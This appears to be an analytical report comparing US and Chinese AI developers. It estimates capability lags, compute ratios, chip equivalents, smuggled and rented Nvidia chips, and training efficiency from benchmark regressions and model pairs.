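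The strongest evidence comes from private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The exact figures are uncertain because they are based on only about 110 results.

DeepSeek V4's measured lag also depends on which benchmarks are used. On those in DeepSeek's own report, V4 matched US models that were about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, found a gap of eight months. In CAISI's software engineering tests, V4 solved 74 percent of tasks on the public SWE-Bench Verified, and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Measured in odds, which correct for the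 100 percent ceiling on scores, GPT-5.5 did 1.5 times as well as V4 on the first test and 4.5 times as well on the second. Some of the difference between the two tests may reflect a real difference in skills, since PortBench involves rewriting programs in another programming language and SWE-Bench does not.

### The choice of tasks

Even honestly run tests give different lags for the same model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but on another set of tests it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

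It isn't clear whether cybersecurity is a relative strength or weakness of Chinese models. It is a strength of GLM-5.2 in CAISI's results, but Barry puts the lag of its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months, longer than the four months Epoch AI found for open-weight models in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

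Task choice can also make Chinese models look worse than they are. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. English-only tests would not measure that advantage.

### Models held back from release

These comparisons all use models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity defenders, because the model could build sophisticated attacks on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at 161 and notes that Anthropic's staff had access to some version of it from February 24.

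Including Mythos Preview, which was not public, widened the gap in points but barely changed the lag. When Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, it was 7.5 points behind the best public US model and about 10 behind Mythos Preview. K3 was 133 days behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the first public US model to reach K3's score, or 142 days behind counting from the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. A non-public model makes the lag much longer only if it reached the Chinese model's score well before any public model did.

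Unreleased models may still distort the measured lag more than this one case suggests. If US laboratories routinely hold back finished models three months longer than Chinese laboratories do, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so the error depends on the difference between the two delays, which outsiders can't observe.

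### How errors reach the compute factor

Rearranging the earlier formula for the lag gives the follower's compute factor:

M = R / G^t,

where t is the lag in years, and R (the compute ratio) and G (the leader's yearly growth) are as before. Suppose that R is 10 and G is 15. A lag of eight months then gives a factor of 1.6, and a lag of three months gives 5.1. With the same count of chips, Chinese developers look either slightly more efficient than their American rivals or five times as efficient, depending on which capability estimate the analyst uses.

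Each month of error in the lag changes M by a factor of 15^(1/12), or about 1.25, whatever R is, so a perfect count of both sides' chips wouldn't reduce the error. If methods improve faster and G is 30, the factor is 1.33. The result also includes whatever the follower gained from distillation. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim expects the gap would be bigger without distillation.

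With the same R and G, the factor for Kimi K3 is 7.6 using the shortest lag from the Artificial Analysis index and 3.0 using the longest lag from the ECI.

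## Counting the compute that each side uses

The factors of 3.0 and 7.6 for Kimi K3 are based on the assumption that US developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. If the true ratio were 6, the factors would fall to 1.8 and 4.6, and if it were 18, they would rise to 5.4 and 13.7. The companies don't publish the numbers needed to calculate the ratio, so analysts have to estimate it. Their estimates depend on which uses of compute they count, how they add up different chips, and whether they include chips that a company rents or hasn't disclosed.

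### DeepSeek V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the best-known compute figure for a Chinese model. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could do all of this in about 57 days.

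These numbers are plausible, though some people doubted them. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, which is a third of the H800's maximum speed on 16-bit numbers and normal for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3 and gets about 2.5 million hours. Anyone can check the parameter count because the model is open-weight, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

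Much of the confusion was about what the figure covers. DeepSeek says the figure includes only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The dollar amount is also a notional rent, so it doesn't measure what DeepSeek spent buying chips.

V3's hours can be compared with those of other final runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. But American developers have also had final runs that used relatively little compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a smaller open-weight model released some months after V3, took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

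### Final runs and R&D compute

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the listing documents to estimate how much of this spending went to final training runs, and compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

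| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Spending on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai reported their R&D totals, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs. They divided the training compute of each released model, in FLOP, by the speed a chip achieves in practice, then multiplied the resulting chip hours by a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Developers spend the money some months before a release, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released one quarter later.

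These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, which is too low because the R&D total still includes the work on them. Z.ai's total covers only compute from outside suppliers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent. The figures also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

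Even so, the choice between training compute and R&D compute matters a lot. OpenAI outspent MiniMax by about 15 to 1 on final runs and by 35 to 1 on R&D compute. Comparing OpenAI's $5 billion for a year of research with V3's $5.6 million for one final run gives a misleading ratio of about 900 to 1. DeepSeek hasn't published its R&D spending, but if V3's final run made up 9.6 to 22.6 percent of the R&D compute cost, the range in the table, the total would have been $25 million to $58 million.

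Counting all R&D compute instead of only final training runs also changes the compute factor. Suppose a follower matches a leader's model with a third of the training compute, a factor of 3. If final runs take up 22.6 percent of the follower's R&D compute and 9.6 percent of the leader's, the factor for R&D compute is about 7. With Z.ai's share of 12.3 percent for the follower, it is 3.8. The extra efficiency comes from experiments that the follower didn't have to run, perhaps because the leader had already shown what works. Denain and Wu expected followers to have higher shares for this reason. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, so the question is still open with data from only three companies.

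### Adding up different chips

Pilz and Khan (2026) of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, give the most direct estimate of the compute gap between developers in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. They estimate that the top five US developers have an average of 1.37 million B300 equivalents each, compared with 130,000 for leading Chinese developers. The ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18.

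A B300 equivalent is a quantity of chips that performs as well as one Nvidia B300, a chip from 2025. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a B300 does 2,500 trillion, so an H100 counts as 0.40 of a B300. This conversion is based only on arithmetic speed, and other kinds of performance give other values. The table's specifications come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), except for the H20's, which come from Nvidia.

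| Chip | B300 equivalents by 16-bit arithmetic | By memory bandwidth | By speed of connections to other chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Pilz and Khan's 10 to 1 ratio compares 8-bit arithmetic. The ratio for memory bandwidth is only about 6 to 1, probably in large part because of the H20. The 2023 export rule limited arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could sell China a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory. A million H20s equal about 60,000 B300s by arithmetic and 500,000 by bandwidth. Huawei's chips also narrow the gap, but much less, because a 910C counts for only a third more by bandwidth than by arithmetic.

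The 80 percent interval, which has a lower bound of 6, expresses uncertainty about the arithmetic ratio. The bandwidth ratio of 6 to 1 is a separate estimate with its own uncertainty, and its true value could be below 6.

The arithmetic ratio is usually the better guide for a large language model's final training run, because pre-training keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. Bandwidth matters more for inference. R&D compute includes both training and inference, because generating synthetic data is inference and reinforcement learning (training a model on its own attempts at tasks) also involves a lot of it. The gap in usable R&D compute is therefore probably between the arithmetic and bandwidth ratios.

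### Huawei's chips in practice

Nvidia's B200 does three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as Huawei's 910C, according to Blablová and Rahman's July 2025 figures. McGuire estimates that the best US chips have about five times the performance of Huawei's best, and expects the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027 based on the companies' published roadmaps. Part of the disagreement is about which speeds to compare, because Nvidia's newest chips gain the most speed on numbers shorter than 16 bits. Huawei has since released the Ascend 950PR, which still lags Nvidia's 2022 H100, according to Feith of the Hudson Institute.

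Memory bandwidth is a smaller weakness for Chinese chips. The 910C moves 3.2 terabytes per second and the B200 moves 8, but the bandwidth of Chinese chips grew about 24 percent a year between 2017 and 2025, compared with 13 percent for other chips. US controls on high-bandwidth memory may slow that growth.

Connections between chips matter most in large training runs. Huawei built the CloudMatrix 384, its own system for linking 384 chips, because the common standard that the 910C otherwise uses is more than ten times slower than Nvidia's connections. The CloudMatrix 384 still has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's system.

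Tables of chip specifications don't cover software. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. According to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*, developers complain that CANN crashes often and is poorly documented, and they have to rewrite and optimize their code to use it. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other large customers to help.

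ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. As of July 2025, all the training runs Huawei had disclosed on its own chips used only several thousand of them. A 910C can therefore count as 0.30 of a B300 in a company's compute total and contribute nothing to its final training runs. It may still help indirectly by taking over inference that would otherwise occupy an Nvidia chip.

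Even the number of chips Huawei makes is uncertain. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, gives figures of 507,000 Ascend chips for 2024, about 2.5 times as many, and 805,000 for 2025, about twice as many. Its count includes chips built around silicon that TSMC had made. The 2025 figure works out to the equivalent of about 220,000 B300s.

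### Chips in China and chips that Chinese companies use

Production figures make the gap look far larger than 10 to 1. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that in 2026 the US will produce about 6.89 million B300 equivalents and Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1. This ratio is a poor estimate of the gap between developers because American chip companies sell to customers worldwide and Chinese developers mostly use chips that Huawei didn't make.

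Other estimates count the chips that a country already has. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* defines a country's compute as its stock of AI processors, each weighted by its effectiveness, and gives a US advantage of roughly 10 to 1. Parrack (2026) puts the advantage at 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Both estimates are close to Pilz and Khan's figure, but they don't confirm the ratio between the leading developers, because a national stock also includes chips that belong to companies with no leading model.

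A count by location also assigns rented chips to the wrong side. Suppose there are 100 units of compute in the United States and 10 in China, but Chinese companies rent 5 of the American units. The ratio of US to Chinese compute is 10 to 1 by location, but 95 to 15, or 6.3 to 1, by user. If the Chinese companies rent 5 units in Malaysia instead, the ratio by user is 100 to 15, or 6.7 to 1. Only the count by user makes sense for measuring efficiency, because a model benefits equally from a chip in Malaysia and a chip in China.

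Chinese companies rent much of the compute they use. TechSpot describes renting from foreign-owned data centers as a central way for them to get advanced Nvidia chips, and says Alibaba and ByteDance train models abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, were going into data centers in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* cites the report. Those chips would equal more than a quarter of the 130,000 that Pilz and Khan give as the average for a leading Chinese developer, and a count of chips in China would exclude all of them.

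Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that remotely accessed and smuggled chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, leaving them out would make the US compute advantage look nearly twice as large as it is, and Chinese developers nearly twice as efficient as they are.

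The US government didn't have a full count either. In August 2026 it was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The November rule on renting may soon change the totals. By early December, data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). A compute ratio from 2026 could be quite wrong for models trained in 2027.

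### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs found evidence in published model weights that four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips. US officials and press reports had already alleged this of DeepSeek and Moonshot, but without technical evidence.

The method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training. A chip generates them from a starting value, called a seed, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Among Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original values. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduce those traces.

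Six models matched Blackwell chips: DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, which includes the H100 and H800. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun also matched Hopper.

The matches themselves look reliable. In a search of this size, the best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above normal variation, while the strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

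A match identifies the chip that created a model's initial values, but that chip may not have trained the model, because a developer could in principle start a model on one chip and train it on others. Specially configured AMD chips could also produce the same pattern. Unemployment Labs excluded them only for V4 Flash, though it considers them very unlikely for the other five models. The study doesn't establish where the chips were, how the laboratories got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls. A Hopper match can't distinguish the H800, which Nvidia designed for China, from the more restricted H100 and H200.

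Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips each final run needed:

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,000 to 1,500 | 250 to 4,500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2,000 to 2,500 | 750 to 6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 to 8,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500 to 600 | 200 to 2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100 to 1,650 | 400 to 6,500 |

These estimates use each model's active parameters and training tokens and assume that the chips ran at 35 percent of their maximum speed, in most cases for two to three months. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

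K3's training compute is estimated from its parameters and training tokens, so learning that its developers used Blackwell chips doesn't raise the estimate. It only means that fewer chips could do the same work. The finding matters more for R&D compute, because a laboratory with access to a few thousand Blackwell chips for a final training run can use them for experiments during the rest of the year. It may also have more chips that it didn't use to train any published model.

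The chip estimates also suggest that Moonshot may have much less compute than the average leading Chinese developer. If K3 was its only large run in a year, used 2,500 chips for two and a half months, and took the same share of R&D compute as final runs at OpenAI or MiniMax, Moonshot's R&D would need about 2,300 to 5,400 Blackwell chips year-round. Even with 8,000 chips for the final run, the total would be at most about 17,000. Inference for customers and the several other models Moonshot released that year would add to this, but 17,000 is far below 130,000. The 10 to 1 average could therefore considerably understate the compute gap between Moonshot and a top US developer, and so understate Moonshot's efficiency.

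### Restricted chips inside China

SemiAnalysis's estimate of undisclosed compute is much larger. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the versions Nvidia made to comply with US rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip.

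A gigawatt measures electrical power, so the amount of compute depends on the type of chip. If the chips alone used all 1.5 gigawatts, they could be 1.25 million B300s or 2.1 million H100s. The H100s would provide about as much compute as 850,000 B300s. If cooling and other equipment used half of the power, these totals would halve, so the range is roughly 425,000 to 1.25 million B300 equivalents. Five developers with Pilz and Khan's average of 130,000 would have 650,000 in total, including any chips they rent abroad.

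The two estimates can both be right if many of the restricted chips belong to smaller companies, cloud providers or the state. But if most of them belong to the leading developers, the estimate of 130,000 is probably too low.

SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate, so outsiders can check only part of the estimate. Nanos and colleagues point to trade statistics in which the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records shipping to China. The two governments count differently, since China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The category also includes ordinary servers, which the US controls don't cover. Nanos and colleagues infer from the high average price that many of the servers contain AI chips, and they put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026.

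The Malaysian project implies a price of about $70,000 per Blackwell chip. At that price, $11 billion would buy nearly 160,000 chips, which would draw about 0.2 gigawatts. The trade data are therefore decent evidence that a substantial number of AI chips reached China in 2026, but most of the 1.5 gigawatts depends on earlier years and on sources that SemiAnalysis hasn't published.

### How hidden compute changes the efficiency estimate

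If a laboratory used three times as much compute as an analyst assumed, its compute factor is a third of the analyst's estimate, because the reference developer would still need the same amount of compute to match the laboratory's score.

The laboratory in the earlier example, which scored 72 percent, had an efficiency factor of 2.8, assuming it used 10²⁵ FLOP. If it actually used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its factor is 0.93, and it is slightly less efficient than the reference developer. Its effective compute is 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP either way, because the model is the same. Hidden compute therefore doesn't affect the comparison of absolute capability, but it can make a developer that used more chips appear to have better methods.

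An error of this size is quite possible. The top of Unemployment Labs' range for Kimi K3's compute is about three times its best estimate. The bottom is well under half the best estimate, and if that figure were correct, K3's factor would more than double.

The correction also changes the estimated benefit of additional chips. Suppose the laboratory gets enough new chips for another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses all of its compute for its next model. If it starts with 10²⁵ FLOP and a factor of 2.8, its effective compute triples to 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it starts with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a factor of 0.93, its effective compute rises by only two thirds, to about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst who overlooks hidden compute will therefore overestimate how much China would gain from buying more chips.

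Errors in estimating US compute matter just as much, and leading US laboratories rarely disclose the training compute of their best models. If the US model in a comparison used half as much compute as an analyst assumed, the Chinese developer's factor is also half as large. And if the Chinese developer trained its model on the outputs of a US one, even a careful count of its chips will miss some of the compute behind its score.

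## What the estimates of US and Chinese efficiency show

Published comparisons of training efficiency put Chinese developers anywhere from well behind American ones to more than ten times ahead. Much of that spread comes from wrong or guessed compute figures, and from comparing new Chinese models with older American methods. When these problems are corrected as far as the data allow, most evidence on the leading laboratories fits a compute factor between about 1 and 5, measured against a leading US developer at the same date. Little evidence supports a Chinese advantage large enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

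### A regression on 809 models

The broadest evidence comes from the regression by Mertens and colleagues, whose 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025. Besides training compute, it adjusts for release date and developer:

log-odds of MMLU-Pro score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect is the gain over time that all developers share. The developer effect is how far a developer's models typically score above or below the level predicted from their compute and release date, compared with a reference group of small developers. The remainder is specific to each model.

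A developer effect d converts to a compute factor of 10^(d/0.79). DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, so its factor is 2.3, meaning a small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute to match a typical DeepSeek model. The table gives this factor for all ten major developers. The ranges reflect only the standard error of each developer's effect. The last column comes from a separate regression on the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute, with the results rescaled so that DeepSeek is 1.

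| Developer | Country | Compute factor, all models | 95 percent range | Compute factor, larger models (DeepSeek = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | US | 62 | 41 to 92 | Not given |
| Microsoft | US | 61 | 37 to 99 | 1.3 |
| 01.AI | China | 23 | 9 to 57 | 0.6 |
| xAI | US | 13 | 0.2 to 950 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | US | 10 | 0.2 to 550 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | US | 9 | 0.2 to 380 | 2.4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 7 | 2 to 22 | 0.2 |
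| Google | US | 6 | 2 to 19 | 1.1 |
| Meta | US | 5 | 1 to 23 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 | 1 |

Across all models, neither country's developers consistently rank above the other's. The three Chinese developers come third, seventh and last. The geometric mean of their factors is about 7. The American mean is about 14, or 8 without Microsoft and Nvidia, whose factors are far above everyone else's. Microsoft's is probably high because of its Phi models, which Epoch AI mentions as an example of how synthetic training data can improve a small model.

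The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that their factors are almost uninformative, probably because these companies' models used far more compute than the small developers' models. Estimating their factors therefore requires extending the line a long way, and the line's slope has a standard error of 0.19. Over a gap of three and a half powers of ten, that error moves the log-odds by 0.67, which is nearly all of OpenAI's standard error of 0.69. If this explains the wide ranges, a wrong slope would shift all three companies' factors in the same direction, so they can be compared with each other more safely than with DeepSeek's or Qwen's.

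Among the larger models, five of the six American developers rank above all three Chinese ones, and the sixth, Meta, ranks below them. I would not put much weight on this difference between the countries, because the compute figures behind it are poor.

### The compute figures behind the regression

Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is 19 times the correct figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴, because they count all of V3's parameters instead of just the 37 billion it uses for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, uses the lower figure.

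The mistake makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. V3's factor should be about 19 times higher. The effect on DeepSeek's average depends on how many of its models are in the data, and Mertens and colleagues say only that there are more than three. If there are four, and the other three have no errors, correcting V3 would raise DeepSeek's average from 2.3 to about 5. It would also move DeepSeek up in the ranking of larger models.

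The American figures may also be wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and other closed developers don't publish parameter and token counts, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. For GPT-4.5 they use 10^27.6 FLOP, about ten times the 3.8 × 10²⁶ in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. If the lower figure is right, OpenAI's factor is also too low. The comparison may therefore overstate the compute used for its two best-known models, 19-fold for one and 10-fold for GPT-4.5.

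Efficiency differs as much between models from the same developer as it does between most developers. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile, even after the regression accounts for developer and period. On a test of difficult mathematics, the spread is 186-fold. Some of this spread is real, because developers specialize models and some training runs go better than others, but errors in the compute data also contribute to it. One efficient Chinese model is therefore weak evidence about the efficiency of Chinese developers in general, or even of the company that made it.

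### How much of the frontier compute explains

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This is the strongest statistical support for the view that total compute decides the contest, and it depends on the same data.

They compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5, whose log-odds are 2.5 higher. More compute contributes +2.9, which is more than the whole improvement. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of developer adds 0.3, while the model-specific remainder subtracts 1.3. With the lower estimate for GPT-4.5, compute would still contribute about 2.1 of the 2.5, so the result is fairly robust.

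As a robustness check, Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which makes DeepSeek V3 the best model of the last period. They attribute 1.5 points of log-odds to its extra compute and conclude that scale still dominates. But that figure relies on the inflated estimate of 10^25.8 FLOP for V3's training compute. With 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the same slope, compute contributes only about 0.5 of V3's 1.8-point log-odds gain over Llama 2. Better methods, data and other factors would then account for almost three quarters of the gain. Refitting the whole regression would change these numbers somewhat, but probably not enough to restore the original conclusion for V3.

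Even for GPT-4.5, the 80 to 90 percent figure covers a period in which the compute of the top models grew by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The compute gap between leading US and Chinese developers is closer to tenfold. On the regression line, a tenfold gap corresponds to 0.79 in log-odds, and the 41-fold spread within developers to about 1.3. Compute can therefore explain most of the frontier's rise over two years even if it does not determine which of two laboratories has the better model in a given month.

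### Pairs of models

Comparing two models directly avoids the regression's averaging, but the result depends heavily on which pair is chosen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* notes that GPT-4.5 took 115 times as much compute as V3 and credits the difference to V3's architecture. This ignores GPT-4.5's higher quality. After correction for guessing, it scores 84.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 73.2 percent for V3. With a slope of 0.79, closing that gap takes 7.7 times the compute, which leaves V3 about 15 times as efficient. With the slope of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found for larger models, closing it takes 31 times the compute, and V3 is only 3.7 times as efficient. If their compute figures are used for both models, V3 is 8 times as efficient with the steeper slope and twice as efficient with the flatter one.

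Using GPT-4.5 as the reference also makes other models look more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had needed less compute for GPT-5, a stronger model, mainly because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. By this comparison, OpenAI itself would appear to have become much more efficient within months. The saving applies only to the final training run, since OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

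DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are a better pair to compare because both are reasoning models and were released close together. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1. If the two models were equally good and equally new, these estimates would make R1 10 times as efficient as o1 in its use of training compute.

Several adjustments lower that estimate. R1 scored slightly below o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so OpenAI could have matched R1 with somewhat less compute than it used for o1. The figure for o1 also assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which came out about seven months before V3, R1's base model. If methods were improving threefold a year, seven months of progress accounts for a factor of nearly 2, leaving a factor of about 5.

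The compute figure for o1 may also be partly circular. In a January 2025 analysis, Epoch AI had no direct compute estimates for GPT-4o and ten other important models, so it inferred their compute from their benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus. This method is reasonable for tracking the growth of compute but unsuitable for measuring efficiency, because it assumes that a model is about as efficient as others with the same score. If the guess for o1 relies on such a figure and OpenAI was more efficient than average, o1 used less than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and R1's factor is below 5.

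### How fast everyone's methods improve

As the R1 example shows, the faster American methods improve alongside Chinese ones, the less remains of a Chinese model's apparent advantage over an older American model.

The regression's period effects imply that a given score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period than in the first. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the estimated gain is roughly 3.5 times a year. The gain was not steady. Compared with the first period, the factor for the middle period is already 7.8, so the regression shows no shared progress between the middle period and the last.

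*The Price of Progress* (2025) gets a similar rate from the cost of running models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To separate better methods from cheaper chips and shrinking profit margins, the study uses only open models, which many companies compete to offer, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement is about threefold a year. This estimate is not fully independent of the regression, since Mertens and Thompson worked on both, and it measures inference rather than training.

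Other estimates are higher:

| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mertens and colleagues | Period effects for MMLU-Pro | About 3.5 times | Not given |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | About 3 times | 1.5 to 6.8 for one science test |
| Ho and colleagues | Later models that match earlier ones with less compute | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Best guess, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
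| MIRI | Overall guess for catching up | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The range for *The Price of Progress* comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the result for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six per year, based on a 2024 study.

Small samples explain part of the disagreement, because fitting a trend to a few models can produce absurd results. Epoch AI mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. It is more likely that Grok 4 was inefficient.

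The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's rate is for catching up to existing capabilities, which developers can do with less compute by training on the outputs of existing models. Epoch AI points out that a leader can't use this method to surpass its own best model. Treating MIRI's rate as progress shared by leaders and followers would therefore overstate the leader's gains and understate the follower's efficiency. Estimates based mainly on pre-training leave out much of the gain from reasoning, which Epoch AI's table of published estimates puts at about tenfold for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. For comparing leading laboratories, rates of 3 to 10 times a year seem most defensible.

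Reasoning also shows that shared advances can reach the two countries at different times. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-mini. For those four months OpenAI had a large efficiency advantage on the relevant tests, and then much of it disappeared.

### Exponential View's factor of 4 to 7

In May 2026 Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the technology newsletter Exponential View put the Chinese advantage at 4 to 7 times, after a week of visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. The title of Huxiu's authorized Chinese translation, *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), compares Chinese AI to Toyota's rise against Detroit.

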